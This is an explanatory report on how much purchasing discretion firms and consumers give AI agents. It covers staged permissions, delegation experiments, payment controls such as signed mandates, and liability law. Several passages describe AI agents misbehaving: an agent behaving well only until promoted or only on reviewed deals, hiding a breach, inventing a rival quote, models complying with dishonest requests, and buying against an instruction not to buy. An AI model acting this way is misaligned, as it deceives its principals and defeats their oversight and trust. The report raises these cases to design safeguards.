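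Quotas can become less useful when needs persist from one month to the next. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) studies an agent whose need switches between two levels. The best rule entitles the agent to claim a certain number of units in a row. Efficiency falls over time, and in the long run the outcome moves to one extreme or the other. A firm could limit this by starting a new quota each year, but it would lose some of the benefit of linking many decisions.

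### Permissions that widen in stages

A firm could combine these ideas by letting its agent make small purchases without approval at first, and larger ones as its record grows. Based on the figures in the first table, the firm might let the agent make purchases alone after 30 clean deals when a mistake would cost up to $300. It might raise that limit to $1,000 after 100 clean deals and to $10,000 after 1,000.

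The early stages are practical, since a firm that makes 200 purchases a year would reach the second stage in six months. The last stage would take five years, and reducing the cost of mistakes would usually be quicker. If the firm buys only from suppliers that let it cancel for $1,000, and can count on noticing a breach in time to cancel, the agent needs 100 clean deals instead of 1,000 to reach the last stage.

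The evidence for each promotion should come from deals of the size the agent would be promoted to. If the firm promotes the agent to $10,000 purchases because it did well with $300 ones, a disloyal agent can behave well until it is promoted. The firm can instead let the agent negotiate large purchases while a person still reviews them, and count only those towards promotion. The agent shouldn't know which deals the reviewer will check, or it could behave well only on those. For the same reason, the firm shouldn't put the schedule of promotions in the agent's instructions.

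Sending an agent back to the beginning after any breach would hold back many good agents. An agent that commits a breach in 0.1% of deals, a third of the rate below which review is no longer worthwhile, still has a 63% chance of at least one breach in its first 1,000 deals. If it commits exactly one, the firm can continue to review its deals until the total reaches about 1,580, when the record again supports a rate below 0.3%. This applies to ordinary mistakes. If the agent deliberately hid what it had done, the breach is also evidence about its loyalty, and the firm should not treat it as a chance error.

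A firm can take permissions back from an AI agent more easily than Sears could from its catalogue division. It can lower the agent's limit in its payment software in seconds, and doing so breaks no promise if the firm never used freedom as a reward.

A firm can use an agent's track record to adjust its spending cap much sooner than to decide to stop reviewing its purchases, because every purchase provides evidence of how much the agent usually overspends, while a breach may appear in only one out of hundreds. Suppose the firm can work out afterwards what it should have spent, and the agent's overspending typically varies by $500 around its average. After 25 purchases, the firm knows the average to within about $200. If it had assumed average overspending of $1,000 and measures $400, it can raise the cap for a contract like the one in the main example from $19,000 to $19,600. It should leave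 out purchases made at the cap, because the agent might have spent more without the limit.

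## Do people give a better-informed agent too little discretion, or too much?

Under-delegation means keeping a decision when handing it over would give a better expected result. For example, a firm may learn from its agent's record that a higher cap would improve its results, and still refuse to raise it. Over-delegation means handing over a decision that the principal would have done better to keep or restrict. Experiments give reason to expect both errors. People who know exactly how good an agent is tend to keep too many decisions for themselves, but people who have to guess what an AI agent will choose tend to assume it is more like them than it is, which could lead them to delegate too much.

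### Principals who kept control at a loss

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model of authority into a card game. At the start of each round, a principal could keep authority or hand it to an agent for that round. The two players then saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Among the face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's favourite, and the other 33 paid nothing. Each player could buy a chance of seeing all the cards. The player with authority then picked a card, and the other could only recommend one.

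A player's own favourite always paid that player 40 points. The researchers varied what it paid the other player:

| Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Better choice in theory | How often principals delegated | Average earnings if they kept authority | Average earnings if they delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
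| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

When the two sides' interests were far apart, principals mostly kept authority, as they should have. When their interests were close, principals should in theory always have delegated, and those who did earned 30% and 45% more than those who did not.

Principals chose whether to delegate, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't in other ways. Fehr and colleagues therefore also asked principals how much effort they expected from the agent. Given those expectations, delegating would have earned principals more in 68% and 92% of the cases in which they kept authority. Inexperience explains only part of their reluctance to delegate. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, the delegation rate rose at first, then levelled off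 at about 56%.

One likely reason is that people dislike being overruled. A principal who delegates and then sees the cards may watch the agent pick the card worth 35 points to her when she knows which one is worth 40. Principals who saw this happen were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who got the same 35 points without seeing the cards. People also delegated more in a version where the principal never saw the cards, and so could not be overruled. If the same holds for AI buyers, an owner who reads all the quotes will find it harder to leave the choice to her agent than one who doesn't read them.

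The money lost in this game is a poor guide to what a firm would lose with an AI agent. Much of the reward for delegating came from human agents working harder once they had authority, and an AI agent may not do the same. Between 30% and 50% of the players without authority made no effort, even though a little effort was worth its small cost.

### Separating the right to decide from the result

A principal might keep a decision because she expects a better result, dislikes risk, or cares what the agent earns. The experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) separates these motives from the value of deciding for its own sake.

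In one of their ten games, a successful project pays the principal 220 points if she chooses its form and 190 if the agent does. A failed project pays her 100. Whoever decides also chooses the chance of success and pays 0.01 times the square of that percentage. A principal who cares only about her average points does best with a 60% chance, which costs her 36 points and leaves her with 136 on average. If the agent decides, she pays nothing, and a 40% chance of success also gives her 136. She should therefore delegate to any agent that chooses at least 40%.

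The principal must name this minimum before she knows what the agent has chosen. She decides if the agent's choice falls below the minimum, and otherwise the agent decides. She does best by naming the level at which she doesn't mind who decides. Suppose she names 65%. Delegation at that level would give her 158.5 points on average, about 17% more than the 136 she gets by deciding for herself.

That gap could still reflect her attitude to risk, so the experiment has a second part. The principal sees the two gambles again, mixed with others and without any mention of delegation, and states the smallest sure payment she would take in place of each. Her attitude to risk and concern for the other player affect these answers too. If she cared only about results, she would value the two gambles equally, because her choices in the first part made them equally attractive.

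On average, the 69 principals valued the gamble they faced when delegating 16.7% more than the one they faced when keeping the decision. They had therefore demanded a better gamble before they would delegate, and the difference measures how much they valued making the decision themselves. It was positive for 83% of them, and the average was positive in all ten games. When Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs, the value of deciding roughly doubled too, so it may still matter when more money is involved. It was also larger when the two sides' interests were close, which is when principals have the most to gain from delegating.

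If one compares the average points from the two gambles instead of the principals' own valuations, the gap is 7.1%. Both figures are shares of the whole payoff, including points the principal would get even if the project failed, so a firm can't apply them directly to the price of a contract.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) replicated the result in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, finding a gap of 17.0% among 60 principals in Cologne. They also had 30 pairs make the principal's decisions jointly. The pairs' average gap was almost the same, at 17.6%, but it was 8.6% for the 21 pairs content with how they reached decisions and 38.7% for the nine in which somebody felt excluded or gave up. In the 2023 published version, Buffat and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and nine pairs are very few, but it suggests that a quarrelling management team may be especially reluctant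 to let an agent decide.

### Does it matter that the agent is a machine?

People might hold on to decisions because they don't want another person to have power over them, in which case they should delegate more readily to software. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested this in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. The first was a person. The second was a computer program that acted for nobody, so keeping the decision gave the principal no power over anyone and no protection from anyone's interference. The third was a program that decided on behalf of a passive person, so keeping the decision gave the principal some power over that person but no independence from a human decision-maker.

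People in both countries valued the right to decide. Ferreira and colleagues compared the three versions and found that the only significant motive was self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision. The motive is not settled, because independence from others did matter in a differently designed experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, which they also describe. Freundt and Herz (2025) offer some support for self-reliance in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice of Autonomy*. They studied large samples of the general population in nine countries and found that many people prefer to choose for themselves even when it brings no benefit. The preference was stronger among those who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity.

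If self-reliance is the motive, replacing a human agent with software will not remove the reluctance to delegate. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found considerable reluctance to delegate to algorithms. Its 50 participants repeatedly picked the winning shape from a pair, and a correct choice either won them £10 or avoided a £10 loss. The winner was random, so they were right half the time however hard they tried. They could delegate each choice to an algorithm after seeing its success rate and fee.

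Delegating was the better option in half the trials. People kept the choice in 47% of these trials when they could win money and in 48% when they could lose it. They made the opposite error, delegating when they should have chosen for themselves, only about 5% of the time. When their own guess was worth £5, an algorithm had to offer an expected £8.15, on average, before people were as likely to use it as not. People thought they were right 57% of the time, and allowing for this overconfidence reduced the £3.15 difference to £2.50. For losses, the corresponding figure was £3.53.

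*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant could delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. People delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to rely on algorithms that outperform them. These results suggest that some apparent distrust of machines is a reluctance to let anyone else decide.

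### Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

Unlike these experiments, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) involved haggling. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. In each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or refused. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns.

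Each group played three games, with a different form of AI help in each. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate moved by itself, and the player could not stop it. All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions that made it better than people at this game. In simulations, groups of AI agents only achieved 59.5% of the greatest possible joint gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people without AI. Players could accept or ignore the help at every turn, and the others could not see whether they had used it.

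| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Proposals made with the AI's help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in the group's share of the possible gain, compared with no AI | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, AI-assisted proposals | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, unassisted proposals | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

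The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. The most popular form of help produced almost no gain for the group, and fewer than one player in five chose the form with the largest gain. One player who preferred the adviser said, "I also like that I still have full control."

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players with the adviser changed 29% of the proposals they had asked it for, and they more often made the trade smaller than larger. Only about 31% of those with the coach changed their offer after hearing its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck with their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

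The table only partly supports this explanation. By the time they reached the other players, the adviser's proposals produced almost as much as the delegate's, 3.20 against 3.29, in nearly the same number of trades. They should have produced much less if changes to the AI's proposals were the main problem. The difference was larger for proposals that players made without help, which were better in the delegate games. This may be because the delegate's offers improved the trading for everyone, but good bargainers may also have been more likely to play for themselves when the only alternative was to give up control. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two explanations.

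The main result is also uncertain. The delegate's 8.4-point gain has a *p*-value of 0.033 before correction, but the researchers compared three forms of help with the baseline, which makes a chance finding more likely. After they corrected for this, the *p*-value was 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The estimate also puts groups with a delegate at about 62% of the possible gain, higher than the all-AI groups, even though the AI made only half of the proposals in the groups with a delegate. The difference could be real, but chance may have inflated the estimate.

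The design has other limitations. The groups without AI came from an earlier study. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond, which left players with an adviser or a coach less time to consider its response. Players with a delegate did not need that time. Because players did not know who was using AI, the experiment cannot show how they would have treated an offer they knew came from an AI.

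It also doesn't show that the players who preferred the adviser were unreasonable. The instructions deliberately left out that the AI was better than they were. The delegate's estimated benefit to each individual was small and uncertain, and much of the group's gain went to other people. Similarly, a firm that lets an AI agent negotiate would share the benefit of a better-designed deal with its supplier, and may reasonably care more about its own share.

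### When people think an AI agent is more like them than it is

The experiments that found under-delegation with a stated success rate or a fixed set of payoffs gave people a fair idea of what they would get from the agent. A real firm has to judge how far its agent's choices will differ from its own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) tested how well people judge this by asking them to make economic decisions about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, and to predict what a generative AI would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals' predictions also followed their own choices, so a cautious person tended to expect a cautious AI.

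This evidence is about beliefs, and a wrong belief does not always lead to a wrong decision. In the service contract, full freedom is better than a fixed $15,000 order as long as the agent leans less than about $2,900. Suppose the firm always believes the lean is half its true size. If the true lean is $2,000, the firm believes it is $1,000 and correctly gives the agent full freedom. If the true lean is $7,000, the firm believes it is $3,500 and correctly keeps the decision. If the true lean is between about $2,900 and $5,800, the firm gives the agent full freedom when a fixed order would be better.

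A cap limits the damage, as it did for the firm that took a $2,500 lean for $1,000. The next table shows what happens when the true lean is $4,000 and the firm believes it is $2,000:

| What the firm does | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Gives the agent full freedom | $4,000 |
| Sets an $18,000 cap, the best one for a $2,000 lean | $2,966 |
| Orders $15,000 whatever the agent knows | $2,887 |
| Sets a $16,000 cap, the best one for the true lean | $2,733 |

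Even with a cap based on the wrong belief, the firm does nearly as well as if it had ignored the agent altogether.

People may also delegate too much to save themselves effort, like the employee who accepts an AI's answer instead of finding her own. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that people may value delegation for its own sake when choosing is unpleasant or when they would rather not be responsible. A manager who values control but not the work of reviewing contracts can therefore insist on signing every one, then sign without reading.

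### Handing over the dishonest part

People may also delegate because it lets them benefit from conduct they would avoid themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and set only its general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. Of these, 12% to 16% were honest.

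People who set a goal could profit from false reports without asking for them. When people gave written instructions to language models, the models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest requests. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

The principals earned more, so this is over-delegation only from the point of view of whoever loses money to the lies. The equivalent for a firm with an AI buyer would be telling it to get the lowest possible price, which it might do by inventing a rival quote. A spending cap would not prevent that, and the firm's owner may prefer not to find out. Die rolls are an artificial test, with no customer relationship or reputation to lose, but "maximise profit" is an ordinary instruction for a purchasing agent.

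### A mistake to correct, or a preference to respect?

If people simply enjoy deciding, an owner who keeps a decision at some cost is no more mistaken than one who pays for an office with a view. The evidence for treating control this way is fairly strong. The preference for control appears in many countries, grows with the stakes and persists through dozens of rounds of practice.

People also seem to have some idea of how much they lose by keeping control. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants how often they had made the right decision about delegating, and the average estimate was accurate. The researchers' conclusion that people knew they were losing money by keeping control goes a little further than the data, because someone can know how many errors she makes without knowing that nearly all of them are failures to delegate. Individuals' estimates were also only loosely related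 to their performance.

Choosing for oneself can have practical benefits that a short experiment leaves out. People who see the results of their choices learn something they can use next time, but in the experiment with shapes there was nothing to learn. The algorithm's success rate was also not in doubt, whereas a supplier's claims about its AI agent may be wrong. A habit of keeping control could therefore be sensible in general and lead to worse results only in the laboratory.

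The case for correcting under-delegation is strongest when someone other than the decision-maker loses money. For example, a purchasing manager may enjoy choosing suppliers while the firm's owners bear the loss. Buffat and colleagues argue that an organisation should care about a decision's outcome, not whether its managers like making it. Agents can lose too. In the card game's last set of payoffs, they earned about 14% more when principals delegated, so both sides lost when principals kept the decision.

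The preference also seems to be partly a rule of thumb that people apply where it doesn't fit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may have come to value choice because their own choices usually suit them better than other people's. That is a good reason to choose one's own novel, but not to guess between two random shapes when an algorithm is right 90% of the time and charges little. If the differences between contented and quarrelling pairs are real, the value people put on control also depends on something unrelated to whether the agent would decide better.

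Both arguments can be right about different people. An owner who spends her own money is entitled to pay for control if she knows what it costs. Suppose each point of harm in the service contract costs her $100. If the agent has a $1,000 bias, replacing the $19,000 cap with a fixed $15,000 order costs her about $750 a year on average. If she still wants to set the figure herself knowing this, nobody has shown that she is wrong. An employee who makes the same choice with the firm's money should have to justify the $750.

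It may also be possible to give people control while giving up less in return. If people mainly want to carry out a decision of their own, a manager, for example, could choose the service package and let the agent negotiate its price. Zhu and colleagues propose another compromise, in which the AI's move takes effect after a short delay unless the user stops it. They did not test this, and it would lose its advantage if users felt they had to check every move.

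Correcting only one of the two errors could make delegation worse. A manager who overestimates how closely an AI agent shares her aims, but dislikes giving up decisions, may delegate about the right amount. If her firm persuades her that the agent is more capable than she is without correcting her view of its aims, she may hand over decisions she was right to keep. Evidence of how well an agent performs should therefore come with examples of purchases where it chose differently from her.

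## What limits do AI buying agents work under today?

A person who has decided how much to leave to an AI buyer still needs software that will hold the agent to that decision. By late 2026, AI companies, retailers and card networks had begun to offer some controls, and each resembles an arrangement from the theory:

| Control | Closest equivalent in the theory | A mistake it can let through |
|---|---|---|
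| Spending limit | A cap | Paying $90, under a $100 limit, for something worth $60 |
| Conditions signed in advance | An acceptance rule | An offer that meets every condition but can't be refunded |
| Approval of each purchase | Formal authority | A sensible-looking order when another shop charges less |
| List of permitted merchants | A delegation set made up of sellers | A poor deal from a permitted seller |
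| Right to return or dispute a purchase | Reversal after the agent has acted | A wrong purchase that the refund rules don't cover |

### Approval of each purchase

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan. It lets the company's personal agents, called dots, pay by card on websites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never gets the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

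These steps let the user catch a wrong item or a wrong total, but they don't show her whether another shop charged less. They also spare her from having to give the agent a maximum price, so the agent has none to reveal.

Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that the practice of approving every purchase should not last, because an agent that needs such approval is only "a faster checkout button". Wagman founded an AI company, Integria AI, and is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School.

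The argument is convincing for cheap, routine orders. Suppose a check takes a minute, which the user values at 50 cents, and a wrong order wastes its whole price. Even if the user catches every mistake, checking $20 orders is worthwhile only if more than one in 40 is wrong. For $2,000 flights, the threshold is one in 4,000.

### Spending limits and merchant lists

In October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, along with a gateway for AI agents and new terms for their use (*Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). Customers will be able to require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Rijo's *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026) gives $50 and $100 as example limits and reports that Walmart planned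 to introduce the profiles within a month.

A round-number cap like $100 can easily be too low. Suppose a household's weekly order should cost anything from $50 to $150, with every amount equally likely, and the agent overspends by $10. The best cap is $140, which gives a typical error of about $9, compared with $10 with no cap. A strict $100 cap would restrict the agent in 60% of weeks and raise the typical error to $21. The household avoids most of this harm if the agent can ask for approval to exceed the cap, but it then has to review more than half of its weekly orders.

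A limit on each order also doesn't control total spending, since an agent can place ten $100 orders. A monthly limit would, and it would give the agent a reason to save money for the weeks when the household needs more.

Agent Profiles will also keep the agent's orders separate from the customer's own, which would help the customer estimate how much the agent usually overspends.

Card networks are building similar controls that could work across many shops. In a June speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister said that Visa's Intelligent Commerce lets approved agents buy within spending limits and that Mastercard's Agent Pay includes controls that consumers set. Visa also partnered with OpenAI that month. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that could eventually buy computing services within limits set by the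 user.

FIS, a payments company, has called for virtual cards made specifically for agents, each with a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry date (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*). The merchant list would help against planted instructions, because an agent that obeyed them still couldn't pay anyone not on the list. It wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing from a permitted merchant.

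A user can get some of this protection without any new product. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on advice to open a separate account with a limited balance for the agent. This limits the total loss even if the agent ignores its instructions, as long as the account has no overdraft.

### How a signed mandate works

When a user sets a limit with one retailer, other retailers and her bank don't learn from it what she asked her agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a shared format for passing on that information in digitally signed records called mandates. Anyone who receives a mandate can check who signed it and whether its contents have changed since.

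In the version that Google published in September 2025, a purchase with the user present works like this:

1. The user says what she wants, and the agent records the request in an intent mandate.
2. The merchant draws up a cart with the exact items and price, and signs it as a promise to supply them on those terms.
3. The user checks the cart and signs it on her own device. This creates the cart mandate.
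4. The card network and the bank can receive a payment mandate, which tells them that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.

The user can also let the agent buy while she is away by signing the intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and a time. For example, she might authorise the agent to buy two concert tickets at up to $150 each as soon as they go on sale. When the agent finds an offer that meets her conditions, it can complete the purchase without asking her to sign the cart.

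The merchant therefore knows what it has agreed to sell and can produce the signed record if the user disputes the charge. The bank learns that an agent was involved but does not need to see the whole conversation between the user and her agent.

A buyer who signs in advance is in effect setting a rule for which offers the agent can accept. A price limit is a crude rule because it ignores quality. With a $150 limit, the agent could buy two seats behind a pillar for $150 but not two excellent seats for $155.

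Proving a limit also conflicts with keeping it secret, because a merchant that can read the user's $150 limit has a reason to charge $150. Wagman wants merchants and payment companies to be able to verify the relevant limits without unnecessarily seeing the user's private instructions.

### What the signature leaves open

A signature can prove what the user authorised but, as Wagman points out, not that the agent understood her preferences, acted in her interest or was free of outside incentives. If the mandate says "two tickets, up to $150 each", two seats behind a pillar within that price comply with it.

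Records can also fail to show that an agent disobeyed. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the AI company's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's shows the charge. All three can be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

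A shop can complete a sale even though the user told her agent not to buy, because she may have given the agent general access to her account weeks earlier. The shop sees that the access is still valid, but it doesn't see her instruction, which stays inside the AI company's system.

The article proposes turning each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. For the shirt, the agent might be allowed to search for 15 minutes but not to buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. The user would approve these limits before the agent started, and software would check each action against them.

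That would let the user catch a mistranslation early, but she could still overlook a condition she had never thought to mention. For example, the traveller whose cheap flight to Washington had a very long layover would probably have approved a mandate that said "cheapest flight".

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the government's standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. But according to Fortune, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the records of all the companies involved.

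### When a deal binds the user

A human agent can bind a principal to a deal that breaks her private instructions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has said and done. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may act for her.

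Suppose a firm tells a supplier that its purchasing manager handles all service contracts, but privately tells the manager to spend no more than $19,000. The manager then signs a contract for $24,000. She lacked actual authority but had apparent authority, so the contract binds the firm unless the supplier had reason to know about the limit. The firm can seek compensation from the manager. If it learns of the overspend and chooses to keep the contract, it ratifies the deal and can no longer refuse to pay the supplier.

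These rules don't apply directly to software, because the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviews its terms. A firm would therefore probably have trouble escaping a $24,000 contract by showing that its software ignored a private limit. It also couldn't claim compensation from the software, and any claim against the software's maker would depend largely on the firm's contract with that maker.

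British law also leaves the question open. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that AI tools have no legal personality and that it is unclear whether they count as legal agents. Guidance from the UK's competition and consumer regulator doesn't address this or raise concerns about whether contracts formed by AI agents are valid. But it holds businesses responsible for how the AI they deploy treats consumers, even if another company developed it.

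Courts have so far dealt mostly with simpler software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to cancel trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the program. This test made sense because the program always responded to the same input in the same way, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent whose developer can't predict its offers.

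A payment limit may not protect a firm from this problem. If the agent agrees to a $24,000 contract by email, the firm's software can refuse to pay, but the firm may still owe the money. A safer course is to tell suppliers beforehand that no order is binding until the firm's purchasing system confirms it. Suppliers then have no good reason to rely on the agent's agreement, and the firm doesn't have to reveal its $19,000 limit.

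### Who pays for a mistake?

Wagman gives the example of an AI agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an airline's counteroffer that removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every company supplied what the agent ordered. Existing card dispute processes may offer some remedy, but they don't clearly settle who should bear a loss caused by the agent's poor judgement.

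Accounts differ on who is liable for a purchase made by an AI agent. Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, the head of an identity-verification company, as saying that banks treat purchases by an authorised agent as the user's responsibility. Cross reports that card network rules make merchants liable by default for disputed purchases by agents. Both can be right, because a merchant may have to refund a cardholder who wins a dispute, but a cardholder who authorised an agent to buy may not win.

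Shoppers' grounds for disputing a purchase also depend on whether they paid by credit or debit card, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covers a November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. The article also reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI companies should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

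Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In the shirt example, this would usually be the AI company, since only its system had the instruction not to buy. If the user had asked for "a nice shirt" and disliked the colour, it would be the user. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made whichever side had not adopted the technology pay for certain kinds of fraud.

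Until such rules exist, a user can reduce her risk by choosing sellers that accept returns. Suppose an agent saves her $10 worth of time on each $200 purchase. If a wrong item is useless to her and she can't return it, she gains on average only if fewer than 5% of purchases are wrong. If she can return it at a cost of $15 in postage and trouble, that limit rises to about two thirds.

Kiplinger reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. In Britain, Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* recommends credit cards because the law gives extra protection for items costing between £100 and £30,000. It is unsettled how far that protection covers purchases by AI agents.

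Some financial companies avoid part of the problem by letting outside agents read customers' accounts but not transfer money from them. Cross lists JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab among these companies.

### A right to use an agent

Shops can also limit an agent's discretion by blocking it. The Straits Times reports that Amazon blocks other companies' agents, while Walmart is building a way to let them in. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) also describes retailers deciding whether and how to admit agents.

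An agent that can't enter some shops will find fewer offers, so its user should lower the standard she sets for an acceptable one.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a limited right for account holders to act through software. A user could authorise an agent to do only what she may already do in her own account, and could withdraw that permission at any time. The agent would act openly as her representative. The right would not cover collecting data in bulk, getting around security checks or ignoring limits on how often a program may contact a site.

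One economic model covers three ways to decide whether an AI agent may use a platform. If the platform decides, it can shut out an agent after the user and the agent's developer have spent time and money adapting to its site. Fearing this, the user and developer invest too little. If the user decides, both invest more, but the developer has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people. Under the third arrangement, the platform must admit agents that meet standards for security, record-keeping and user consent, but may refuse the rest.

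In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification causes less economic loss than giving full control to either side. The simulations use illustrative figures, so they don't show that the same would hold for any real shop. The benefit also depends on whether certifiers can recognise unsafe agents and whether small developers can afford certification.

### Terms other than price

The biggest gap in current controls is that they barely specify what makes a purchase good. According to Wagman, agents' permissions still centre on price limits, timing and product details, and rarely include the user's priorities or the compromises she would accept.

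Suppose the family with the $5,000 budget can choose between two trips on the right weekend, and has a 10% chance of having to cancel. The first trip costs $4,700 and is nonrefundable, and bags cost another $200 at the airport. Its hotel is far from the beach, and the family would pay $400 more to stay on the beach. The second trip costs $5,200, is fully refundable, and includes bags and a hotel on the beach.

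The cheaper trip costs the family $5,240 on average, because they pay $4,700 whether or not they go and have a 90% chance of paying the other $600. The more expensive one costs them $4,680 on average, because they pay for it only if they go, but the budget allows only the cheaper one.

As with the laptop order, a limit on an adjusted cost would lead to the better choice. Wagman's rule, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", is easier to write and would at least alert them to the problem. For a service contract, a firm could require its agent to ask before accepting automatic renewal, a term longer than a year or repairs that take more than four hours.

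A user can already put such conditions in her instructions, but if the payment system checks only the price, the seller and the date, she has to rely on the agent to obey the rest. If the signed cart listed refund and renewal terms in a standard form, software could check them before payment and refuse any cart that broke her conditions.
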